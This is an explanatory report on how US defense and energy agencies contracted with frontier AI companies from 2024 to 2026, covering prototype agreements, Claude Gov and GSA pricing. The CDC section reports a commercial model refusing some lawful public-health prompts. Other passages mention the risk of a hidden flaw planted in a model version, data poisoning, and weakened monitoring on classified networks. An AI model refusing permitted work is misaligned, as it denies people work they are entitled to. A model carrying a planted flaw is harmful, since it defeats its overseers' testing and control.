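# Frontier AI companies' contracts with US defense and energy agencies, 2024–2026

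## How a US agency buys access to an AI model

Between 2024 and 2026, frontier AI companies (the American companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) became suppliers to the US military and to the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. Their customers are the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) and the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is responsible for nuclear weapons. The government neither owns these companies nor commissioned their models, so much of what it may do with a model depends on the agreements it signs with them.

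An agency usually buys access to a model rather than a copy of it. Its staff send requests to a data center, often one owned by a cloud company such as Amazon, and receive the model's answers. The model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. AI companies guard the weights closely because anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without its developer.

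Access comes with a usage policy, which lists what customers may not do. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for example, barred customers from using the company's model, Claude, to design weapons, track people without their consent or run "battlefield management applications". Anthropic also reserved the right to cut off anyone who broke the rules. A military that accepted those terms as written could use Claude for little more than paperwork.

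### The rules change in 2024

OpenAI was the first of the companies to loosen its rules on military use. Until January 10, 2024, its policy page prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), the company rewrote the page that week, keeping a ban on developing or using weapons but dropping the ban on military use. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes the aim stated in the company's changelog, "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new wording put compliance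 with the law ahead of safety, and that much warfare is lawful. Her concern became relevant two years later, when the Pentagon was demanding contracts that allowed every lawful use.

Anthropic kept its general prohibitions and wrote exceptions to them. Under the policy that took effect on June 6, 2024, it could agree to different restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judged the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published the same month, described the first exceptions. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on weapons design, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic also put two of its models on sale in Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence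 agencies.

OpenAI's change was easier for outsiders to see than Anthropic's, because OpenAI edited a public page and a reporter could compare the old text with the new. Anthropic moved the limits that mattered into individual contracts, and outsiders know only what one of the parties chooses to disclose about them.

The White House followed on October 24, 2024, with its *National Security Memorandum on AI*. President Biden reasoned that agencies would have to work with industry because the computing power and expertise behind the new models were largely "concentrated in the private sector". The White House gave the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to form a working group on buying AI. The group's recommended changes to federal purchasing rules were due by May 2025, after a new administration had taken office. They were to include objective measures of safety and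 simpler procedures for firms without experienced contracting staff. Biden also told NNSA to build the capacity to test models for nuclear and radiological risks, with companies taking part voluntarily, and to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a frontier model.

President Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on June 5, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Trump was concerned about what an AI company might do, whereas Biden had worried mainly about what the model itself might do.

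### Prototype agreements and ordinary contracts

The Pentagon often uses a prototype agreement for new technology. This is one form of what the statute calls an "other transaction", a binding contract that is not covered by the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchases. The Pentagon committed more than $18 billion through other transactions for prototypes and production in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion eight years earlier, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress.

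GAO says the two sides start with a "blank sheet of paper". They can negotiate terms that procurement rules would otherwise supply, including those on termination, audits, intellectual property and disputes. An AI company can try to write its usage policy into the agreement, which the Pentagon is free to oppose.

A commercial chatbot may seem an odd sort of prototype, but the law counts a novel application of commercial technology for defense purposes. The Pentagon must also meet at least one of four conditions:

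- at least one "nontraditional" defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part;
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors;
- government and industry share the cost;
- a senior procurement official approves the deal because of exceptional circumstances.

Nontraditional does not mean small. GAO put Microsoft in that class, with $1.7 billion in commitments over four years.

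Every such agreement has a ceiling, the most the agency may pay under it. Obligated funds, the money the agency has committed so far, can be far lower. Announcements tend to give the ceiling. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to four frontier AI companies (CDAO, 2025).

The follow-on work can be worth more than the prototype. If the Pentagon chose the company through competition and the project succeeds, it may buy the production version from the same company without a new competition. It must give notice of that possibility in both the solicitation and the agreement, according to the *Contracting Cone*, a guide from Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers. Although these agreements fall outside the rulebook, the university lists the Procurement Integrity Act and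 the statutes on spending public money among the rules that still apply. A disappointed competitor may also be able to sue in the Court of Federal Claims.

The public can usually find the parties and sums in federal spending data, but can seldom find the terms. GAO has warned that these agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Pentagon itself does not know how many prototypes led to production, because it does not systematically track the ordinary contracts that result from them.

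An ordinary contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation leaves the two sides fewer terms to write themselves, because the regulation supplies standard clauses. One of them lets the government end the contract for its own convenience, even if the supplier is not at fault. The clauses are public, so an outsider knows much of the contract before seeing it. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, ten planned to move from prototype agreements to standard contracts for production, and officials cited better insight into costs as one reason. Commercial software is a partial exception. The government generally buys it under the seller's customary license, if the license is consistent with federal law and meets the agency's needs. A company's usage policy can become part of an ordinary contract this way, and the public may never see the version that the agency accepted.

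### Buying through somebody else

Much of the Pentagon's use of frontier models began through prime contractors, the firms that hold contracts with an agency. A prime contractor builds a software platform and includes an AI company's model as one component, so the Pentagon does not buy the model directly from its developer. In its July 2025 notice, CDAO mentioned several such platforms, including the Maven Smart System and an Army workspace that runs on software from Ask Sage, but did not say whose models they used.

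In a subcontract, the agency has a contract with a prime contractor, which has its own contract with the AI company. The agency and the AI company may have no agreement with each other. The Pentagon got Claude this way. The judge in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon found that the military had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). It was the partners who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Subcontracts are also the hardest arrangement for outsiders to trace, because spending records name the prime contractor but only some of its subcontractors. Working as a subcontractor does not protect a company from government action, though. In 2026, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that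 repeatedly act against his AI policy, including those working as subcontractors.

Civilian agencies and the Pentagon can order from government-wide price lists. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, runs the main one, the Multiple Award Schedule. MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes it as a long-term contract for buying commercial goods and services from pre-approved vendors. GSA settles the price and the basic terms once, and each agency then places its own orders. In August 2025, GSA listed a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025) and also added Claude.

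Those were introductory prices. In September 2026, GSA announced a 27-month offer under which agencies pay half price for OpenAI's models, billed by the amount of text processed, with no minimum order. Anthropic offers a 40% discount, also with no minimum, Wilkinson (2026) reported in October in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The company must honor its price, but the agency has no obligation until it places an order and can stop ordering at any time.

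A price list is the most public route, and it lets GSA set conditions for many buyers at once. According to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, GSA claimed a license to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose" in an early draft of a standard AI clause, but retreated from that in the June 2026 version. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency issued its clause on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking, and Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that it took effect on October 19. Anyone could read and comment on the drafts, while prototype agreements are closed to people outside the negotiations.

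### Memorandums and the national laboratories

A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a signed statement that two parties intend to cooperate. It normally doesn't oblige either party to pay or deliver anything, and either can withdraw. The Department of Energy signed MOUs with 24 organizations, including all four of the main frontier AI companies, for its Genesis Mission, a program to build a national AI platform for science. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists the signers but not the terms. It describes the signers as organizations that had either expressed interest or already had projects under way with the department and its laboratories. A company on the list may therefore be doing a lot of work for the department or none yet, and any real obligations are in other documents.

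Those documents often involve a national laboratory. The Department of Energy owns 17 of these laboratories, and contractors run all but one. At Los Alamos in New Mexico, the government owns the land, buildings and supercomputers, but the scientists work for the managing contractor, Triad National Security, a company formed by the Battelle research institute, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System. The department sets the laboratory's mission, reimburses Triad's costs and pays it a fee.

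The contractor that manages a weapons laboratory looks after government property and works mainly for one customer. If the Department of Energy is unhappy with the contractor, it can hire another and keep the laboratory, as it did in 2018, when Triad took over Los Alamos and most of the staff changed employer. A frontier AI company that works at the laboratory brings its own property, which it also sells to millions of other people. An agency that dismisses the company keeps whatever the model has already produced, but it loses the model unless it holds the weights and the right to go on using them.

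Laboratories can buy AI services as any business would, with the managing contractor signing the order. They can also make a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, which is a contract for joint research rather than a purchase. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities but may not pay the company, which may contribute money, people and technology. The partners agree in advance who will own any resulting inventions, and the government keeps a license to use them. The partners can also keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. In practice, the public tends to learn the partner's name and the subject of the research but little about the conditions.

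### Security approvals

Under any of these agreements, an agency can use a model on sensitive data only after further security approvals. A cloud service needs authorization under FedRAMP, the government-wide program that checks the security of cloud products and grades them low, moderate or high. The Pentagon also has its own Impact Levels, of which 4 and 5 cover sensitive unclassified information and 6 covers information classified up to Secret. A company whose staff will handle classified material also needs a facility clearance, a finding that the company itself can be trusted with that material.

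The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic received its Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025, Claude gained approval at FedRAMP High and at Impact Levels 4 and 5. These approvals cover data protection, not whether the model gives sound answers about subjects such as missiles or reactors.

### Seven questions for every agreement

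The form of an agreement settles only part of who controls the model. The rest depends on the answers to seven questions.

1. Who decides the permitted uses? The company may keep a list of prohibitions, or the government may obtain an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves the law as the only limit.
2. Who holds the model? The weights may sit with the developer, with a cloud company or on a government machine, and whoever has them is in a position to keep the model running after a quarrel.
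3. Who may change it? Developers replace their models every few months. A new version may refuse a task that the old one performed, or do worse at something a team had come to rely on.
4. Who tests it, and before or after it goes into use? A developer's own tests may never touch the classified work an agency has in mind.
5. Who sees how it is used? Developers can monitor ordinary commercial customers for misuse. On a classified network they may see nothing at all, and then a usage policy is only as good as the customer's word.
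6. Who owns the results? This covers the answers and computer code a model produces, any version adapted with government data, and the question of whether the company may train future models on that data.
7. How can either side leave? The grounds for termination matter, and so does the time it takes to install a replacement. In its June 2026 draft clause, GSA proposed to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause.

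## The four Pentagon awards of 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed prototype agreements with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI in July. Military staff had mostly accessed frontier models through other firms' platforms, but these agreements were directly between CDAO and the developers.

Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon had committed about $2 million to each company. Headlines tended to present the ceiling as the contract's value. Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025) is typical, although the article's first sentence includes "up to".

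### Form, duration and money

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) describes OpenAI's award as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement", meaning that the two sides set the price in advance, regardless of the company's eventual costs. OpenAI was to develop prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains" ("enterprise" is the Pentagon's word for its office work). Most of the work was expected to take place in and around Washington and finish in July 2026. CDAO obligated $1,999,998 from its research budget at signing.

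The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists awards with identical terms and amounts for Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, a San Francisco company. xAI is not listed, but CDAO announced that day that its four partners were Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so AIQ Phase is almost certainly the company through which xAI holds its award.

The agreements run for two years, although the July 2026 date suggests one. HigherGov, a website that republishes federal contract data, gives an end date of July 14, 2027 for the agreements with Anthropic (*HQ08832590014*), Google (*HQ08832590013*) and AIQ Phase (*HQ08832590015*). OpenAI's agreement (*HQ08832590012*) originally ended on June 15, 2026, but HigherGov reports that an amendment extended it by a year.

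At signing, CDAO obligated just under $8 million across the four contracts, about 1% of their combined $800 million ceiling. To reach the ceiling, it would have to exercise every option on all four, which "isn't guaranteed", according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*.

OpenAI's record shows that the ceiling is a poor predictor of the amount obligated. By March 31, 2026, more than nine months into the agreement, the Pentagon had still obligated only about $2.0 million. The amendment had raised the agreement's recorded potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. At the time of the award, Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) contrasted it with Pentagon technology contracts that advertise huge sums but guarantee only a small percentage, because OpenAI's work was due to finish within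 about a year. Through March 2026, however, the agreement looked very much like one of those contracts.

### What each company offered

CDAO wanted the companies to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas", but did not say which areas. An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of steps and acts on the results, for example by booking a hotel instead of only suggesting one.

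OpenAI (2025) described an administrative pilot program that would look at how service members and their families get health care, how staff examine data on programs and purchases, and how to support cyber defense. A CDAO official gave a more military account, telling DefenseScoop that the Pentagon needed OpenAI's experts to help build workflows that would "increase Joint Force lethality and enterprise efficiencies". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon tapping OpenAI, other vendors for ‘frontier AI’ projects* also noted that CDAO's list of warfighting uses for another AI program the year before had included weapons development and testing. OpenAI said that every use had to comply with its policies, which prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. If those policies applied unchanged, they ruled out part of what CDAO called warfighting.

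Anthropic was the most specific about how it would do the work. It promised to work with the Pentagon to find promising uses and then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning further trained on the department's own material. It also promised to help defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI, and to exchange performance data and feedback with the military.

*Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) lists what the Pentagon "may deploy": Google's specialized AI chips, its Agentspace software and its data centers across the continental United States. Alongside its own award, xAI launched Grok for Government, a set of products built around its Grok chatbot. DefenseScoop reported that agencies could also buy these products through GSA.

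These descriptions do not list deliverables. An OpenAI spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the applications were "yet to be determined" and that the contract's purpose was to scope future partnerships. The Pentagon described a first phase in which each company would spend several weeks discussing military problems and possible prototypes with the government team. Two million dollars would be a reasonable price for such exploratory work, but very little for a finished system that the whole military could use.

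### What came of them

Two months after the July awards, the Pentagon had not publicly acknowledged ordering any work under the four agreements, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon’s ‘uniquely troubling’ deal with Musk-owned xAI*. More of the paperwork came out a year later because The Intercept sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports on records covering all four companies. Biddle's companion article, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

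If a company supplies a model that hardly ever refuses, it has to rely much more on the customer's promise to follow its usage policy. The customer's request shows that it wanted such a model while OpenAI was publicly stressing its policies, but does not prove that OpenAI delivered one.

OpenAI had said the project was "structured to lead into a potential follow-on production agreement". The contract data lists all four awards as competed, which meets one of the conditions for buying a production version without a new competition.

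The Pentagon has since expanded its dealings with three of the four companies. In May 2026 it announced agreements to use technology from OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, on classified networks. On August 31 it added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, where Google's Gemini was already available (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT arrived later than planned. *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) had reported in June that OpenAI was working with CDAO on a summer launch. It is unclear whether any of these arrangements are follow-on production from the 2025 prototypes or separate purchases. In February 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, the fourth company, but a federal court held the order unlawful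 in August.

### The objections to xAI

Days before CDAO announced the July awards, Grok posted a string of antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer called the xAI contract "wrong" and "dangerous" on the Senate floor and demanded to know its terms. Musk had only recently been cutting other companies' government work as an adviser to Trump (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*), which made the award more awkward.

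Glenn Parham, a technical lead at CDAO who had helped plan the program, told NBC News that work on it began in October 2024, the month of President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security. He said nobody had held "a single discussion" with xAI by the time he left in March 2025. "It kind of came out of nowhere," he said (NBC News, *Musk's xAI was a late addition*, 2025). Parham's account is good evidence that xAI was not in the original plan, but it can't establish why CDAO added the company, because he had left by then. CDAO did not answer written questions about the reason.

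The Pentagon defended the choice in general terms. It told NBC News that several frontier models had produced "questionable outputs", but that the risks "did not warrant excluding" the models from prototyping and that it would manage those risks during the prototype process. It also said that each company had to get its models authorized for the government networks they would run on.

Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that the Pentagon benefits from working with as many organizations as possible. This is a fair defense of a small experiment, and CDAO had committed only $2 million to xAI, but it is a weaker defense of using Grok in the Pentagon's work. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, worried that a model summarizing intelligence for a commander could present false information as fact.

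Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2025 to ask whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, what xAI had agreed to do, and who would be accountable for failures. Her office added in *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025) that there was no sign that the contract limited Musk's ability to collect and use national security data. Outsiders could not verify this without the text of the contract. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop only that the department replies to members of Congress directly.

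After Hegseth announced that Grok would join the Pentagon's network, six Democratic senators asked in February 2026 whether Musk's social media company X or any other third party would have access to the military's prompts, outputs and logs. In their letter, published by Senator Ossoff's office (2026), they noted that SpaceX, already a defense contractor, had acquired xAI.

By March, according to press reports, the Pentagon had agreed to allow Grok on classified systems. Warren (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that a classified review by the National Security Agency had found security concerns with Grok that did not apply to other models. People who had reviewed the chatbot for the government told the newspaper that it was also more susceptible to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by feeding it manipulated information. Warren asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok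 through its usual testing and evaluation. In a July 6 letter about the newer classified-network contracts, Warren (2026) complained of a "continued refusal to provide Congress or the public with answers".

Parham had also predicted that xAI would need much longer than its rivals to get its models into government systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had each spent over a year getting authorization, and xAI had not been through that process when he left. However, Grok and ChatGPT arrived on GenAI.mil on the same day.

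### The seven questions

The companies initially had a say in how their AI could be used. OpenAI stated publicly that its policies governed every project. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy for military work as allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibiting mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Those were terms that Anthropic's platform partners had accepted, and the terms of its CDAO agreement may differ. Google's announcement mentions no limits. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, which conflicted with any limits the companies still placed on lawful uses.

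Less public information is available about who holds the models. Anthropic said that its versions for national security customers ran on Amazon's infrastructure. Google mentioned air-gapped equipment, which has no connection to outside networks and could run a model on government premises, but did not say that CDAO had ordered any. Anthropic planned to fine-tune its models itself. Fine-tuning normally alters a model's weights, so a prototype fine-tuned on Pentagon data would combine Anthropic's most valuable property with what the model learned from that data, and each side would have a reason to want control of it.

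On testing, the Pentagon pointed to its network authorizations, which mainly concern security. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's policy change in 2024, wanted much more than that. She argued in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that independent checks of a developer's claims have always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The Pentagon had recently shrunk its operational testing office, and outside experts were asking whether CDAO still had any staff working on responsible AI.

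The court found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model and had no technical means of enforcing its policy. The performance data Anthropic hoped to exchange with the Pentagon would therefore depend on what the Pentagon chose to share.

Either side could presumably let an agreement expire in 2027, and CDAO could simply decline to spend more than its first $2 million. That gave the Pentagon a cheap way out at the prototype stage. Beyond this, neither the Pentagon's notices nor the announcements by CDAO, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google include:

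- the usage policy that applied to each agreement, with any exceptions;
- the deliverables, and the conditions for paying out more of the ceiling;
- where the weights would sit, and who had to approve a new version of a model;
- the tests that a prototype had to pass before anyone relied on it;
- who could read prompts and logs, and whether a company could train future models on them;
- who would own the prototypes, including any model fine-tuned on military data;
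- the grounds for ending an agreement early, and how much notice each side had to give.

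## Government versions of commercial models

A frontier AI company can adapt its product for government by training the model further to change its behavior, modifying the software that screens requests, writing new terms of use, or installing the model on computers approved for sensitive data. Products labeled for government vary considerably in how many of these changes they include, and some are close to the ordinary business product but run on more secure servers.

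Anthropic made all four changes for Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security customers. The details are public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026 and had to explain to a judge how the product works. Much of the technical evidence comes from a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of Anthropic's public sector business. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated his main points as undisputed, and the government's own lawyers relied on his description of the Pentagon's tests.

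### What Anthropic changed in the model

By June 2025, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were using Claude Gov, according to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). Only people working in classified environments could access it.

Anthropic made Claude Gov by fine-tuning Claude, drawing on feedback from the agencies that used it. Among other changes, Claude Gov is better at understanding defense documents, interpreting cybersecurity data, and using languages and dialects that matter to intelligence agencies.

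Claude Gov also refuses fewer requests, which matters more for the question of control. A commercial model may refuse to work on a document marked secret because it can't tell whether the user is authorized to have it. Everyone on a classified network has a clearance, and a model that kept refusing to read classified reports would be useless there. Anthropic said in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that Claude Gov was also less likely to refuse requests about military operations and threat analysis. At the launch, Anthropic said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its others, but it gave no refusal rates, so the announcement doesn't show how much less they refuse.

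### Which protections survive

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, real-time safeguards and a usage policy. The court found that Claude Gov also has some of this protection.

Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which leads the model to decline certain requests. This tendency is part of the model's weights, so it remains even on a classified network that Anthropic cannot access. Claude Gov retains it but refuses less often. Refusals are a weak way to enforce a contract, however, because an analyst can ask the model to sort a million phone records without revealing whose they are or what the agency will do with the results.

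The real-time safeguards are separate software that can detect harmful activity as it happens. For commercial customers, they may block an answer, and Anthropic's current usage policy allows it to warn, slow down or cut off a user it suspects of breaking the rules. Claude Gov has very little of this. A limited monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block anything or affect the model's behavior. The scores might still help the Pentagon or its contractors find misuse by their own staff, if anyone there reviews them.

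There are sensible reasons for cutting back the safeguards. A false alarm that blocked an answer during a military operation could get people killed, and letting a company's staff read prompts from outside would defeat the purpose of a classified network. But Anthropic then lacks the tools it uses to catch commercial customers who break its rules. It would find out that somebody had used Claude Gov for a prohibited purpose only if a person with access told it.

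That leaves the usage policy, which the court described as "a purely contractual limit" on the Pentagon's work.

### What the Pentagon's version of the policy allowed

By January 2026, the policy that Anthropic's platform partners had accepted for Pentagon work was much broader than the company's first government exceptions in 2024. It allowed offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection, as well as foreign intelligence analysis. The 2024 exceptions also covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the second-lowest level on Anthropic's own risk scale.

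The Pentagon's version always banned two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were narrower than the commercial rules on the same subjects. Anthropic currently forbids ordinary customers to track anyone of any nationality without consent, while the Pentagon's surveillance ban protected only Americans. Anthropic also forbids ordinary customers to develop software for aiming and firing weapons. In its complaint, it described the use prohibited to the Pentagon as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight", which would allow many uses of Claude in operations that people direct.

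The policy also contained other restrictions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case before the federal appeals court in Washington, mentions the two bans "among other things". During talks that began over GenAI.mil in the fall of 2025, Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions but not these two, and the disagreement grew into the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon.

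### The route to a classified network

Military users got Claude through other companies' software. In November 2024, Anthropic and the data analysis company Palantir announced a partnership to offer Claude to intelligence and defense agencies on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic later said that Palantir had integrated Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks", so an analyst might use it as one feature of a larger program. Claude's tasks included processing complex data, identifying trends and reviewing documents. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic cited press reports that Claude was the Pentagon's most widely used frontier model and the only one on its classified systems.

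The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors for the Pentagon, granted Anthropic a facility clearance after an 18-month review. The usage restrictions were already in force when it did so, and the court found that the Pentagon did not then regard them as a sign of a security risk.

Every new model has to pass its own tests, even though the company already has a clearance. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Cloud providers and the Pentagon then test its security and evaluate its behavior before the Pentagon approves it for operational use. The evaluators write prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with baselines from other models and with what people would write. Anthropic answers their questions and responds to their feedback, but does not run or supervise the evaluation.

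This is more independent testing than the Pentagon described when it defended its 2025 awards, citing mainly network security approvals. Realistic prompts are a good way to find out whether a model can do a job, but they are less effective at exposing rare faults, because a language model's output is partly random and the same question may get a different answer the next time. A hidden flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances would be even harder to find, and the Pentagon later argued that Anthropic might plant one in a new version.

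The court found it undisputed that, once the model is in use, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model is also static, so it does not learn from the work it does. A conventional software company might send out small updates every week, but to change Claude Gov, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one and start testing again.

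The government had not always accepted this. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, claimed in a declaration for the Washington case that the company could affect its models even after delivery. Anthropic replied that there was no "back door or remote kill switch". The Pentagon would have granted access to any Anthropic engineers who worked on a deployed model and would supervise them. By the time of the California ruling in August 2026, government lawyers had shifted their argument to the danger of future versions.

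The Pentagon therefore has most of the practical control over a model already on its classified systems. It can keep the model running during a dispute, and Anthropic has no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from breaking the usage policy. Anthropic's leverage comes from its contracts with the partners and from its next model, which the Pentagon will want because AI models go out of date quickly.

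### Refusals at the Centers for Disease Control

In 2025, the general commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. It is unclear what they asked. Dangerous pathogens are a likely subject, since a laboratory trying to contain a disease may ask much the same questions as someone trying to spread it. Anthropic currently forbids commercial customers from designing or testing biological agents to change how easily they spread or how well they resist treatment.

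Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The fix apparently took time, since Anthropic still described the issue as "almost resolved" in an email to the Pentagon in December 2025 or later. The court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

Government lawyers nevertheless brought up the incident repeatedly in the lawsuit. It supports a modest version of their case, because a company's rules for the general public had obstructed a federal agency's lawful work. But the problem arose because the CDC was using a product that nobody had adapted for it, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it learned of it. Commercial customers can now avoid some such refusals too, because life scientists may apply for adjusted safeguards through an Anthropic verification program.

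### ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok for government

Anthropic's competitors have promoted their government products mainly for their hosting, security approvals and extra features. In January 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Gov, which agencies could run in their own Microsoft Azure cloud for more control over their data. That August, however, OpenAI offered the whole federal workforce ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large businesses.

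Gemini for Government is a software bundle that Google Cloud advertised as a "complete AI platform" with a search engine for an agency's own files, image and video generation, and NotebookLM, a tool for asking questions about documents. It came with ready-made AI agents for research, and employees could build their own. These features make Gemini more useful in an office, but adding them is different from retraining a model to handle secret documents.

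Grok for Government gave agencies access to xAI's commercial models and let them apply for more. Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* (2025) reported that the government-wide offer included an "upgrade path" to higher FedRAMP and Pentagon security levels for custom work, which suggests that the basic product was meant for less sensitive data. FedScoop noted that xAI had also released an older model, Grok 2.5, for anyone to download. An agency could run it on its own computers without xAI's help, though the model was by then well behind the Grok 4 models in the government offer. Agencies could do the same with downloadable models from OpenAI and Google.

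Running ChatGPT Gov in an agency's own cloud and running Claude Gov on a classified network both affect who can read the agency's prompts. Hosting does not make a model refuse fewer requests. The contract, not the hosting, determines whether the developer's usage policy still applies, whether its monitoring software comes with the model, and who tests new versions, so these terms may differ between two agencies using the same product.

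Anthropic's names for its government products are easy to confuse. Claude for Government is a product that GSA (2025) described as suitable for sensitive unclassified work at FedRAMP High, while Claude Gov is Anthropic's name for its models on classified networks. The court referred to the Claude for Government offer as a deal to deliver Claude Gov. The products differ in who controls changes; GSA promised agencies "continuous updates" to Anthropic's frontier models under the Claude for Government offer, but a new Claude Gov model has to wait for the Pentagon's tests.

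### A dollar or less per agency

In August and September 2025, GSA arranged for agencies to get all four companies' products at nominal prices through OneGov, its program for negotiating with suppliers on behalf of the whole government. OpenAI's offer came first, on August 6. Anthropic's followed six days later and also covered Congress and the courts. GSA (2025) announced a lower price from Google on August 21, and GSA (2025) announced an even lower one from xAI in late September.

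| Company | Products | Price per agency | Length of offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise, Claude for Government | $1 | Up to one year |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 |

Google's end date is less certain than the others. *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft, gives September 30, 2026. That is the last day of the government's fiscal year, so GSA may have meant the fiscal year when it said 2026.

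The discounts were large. ChatGPT Enterprise had been on GSA's price list at $191 per user per year, a GSA spokesperson said in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. An agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 at that price, but under the new deal it paid $1. Grok had cost $25.67 per person on orders of 501 to 750 licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk’s xAI for heavily discounted access*, so the smallest such order would have cost about $12,900.

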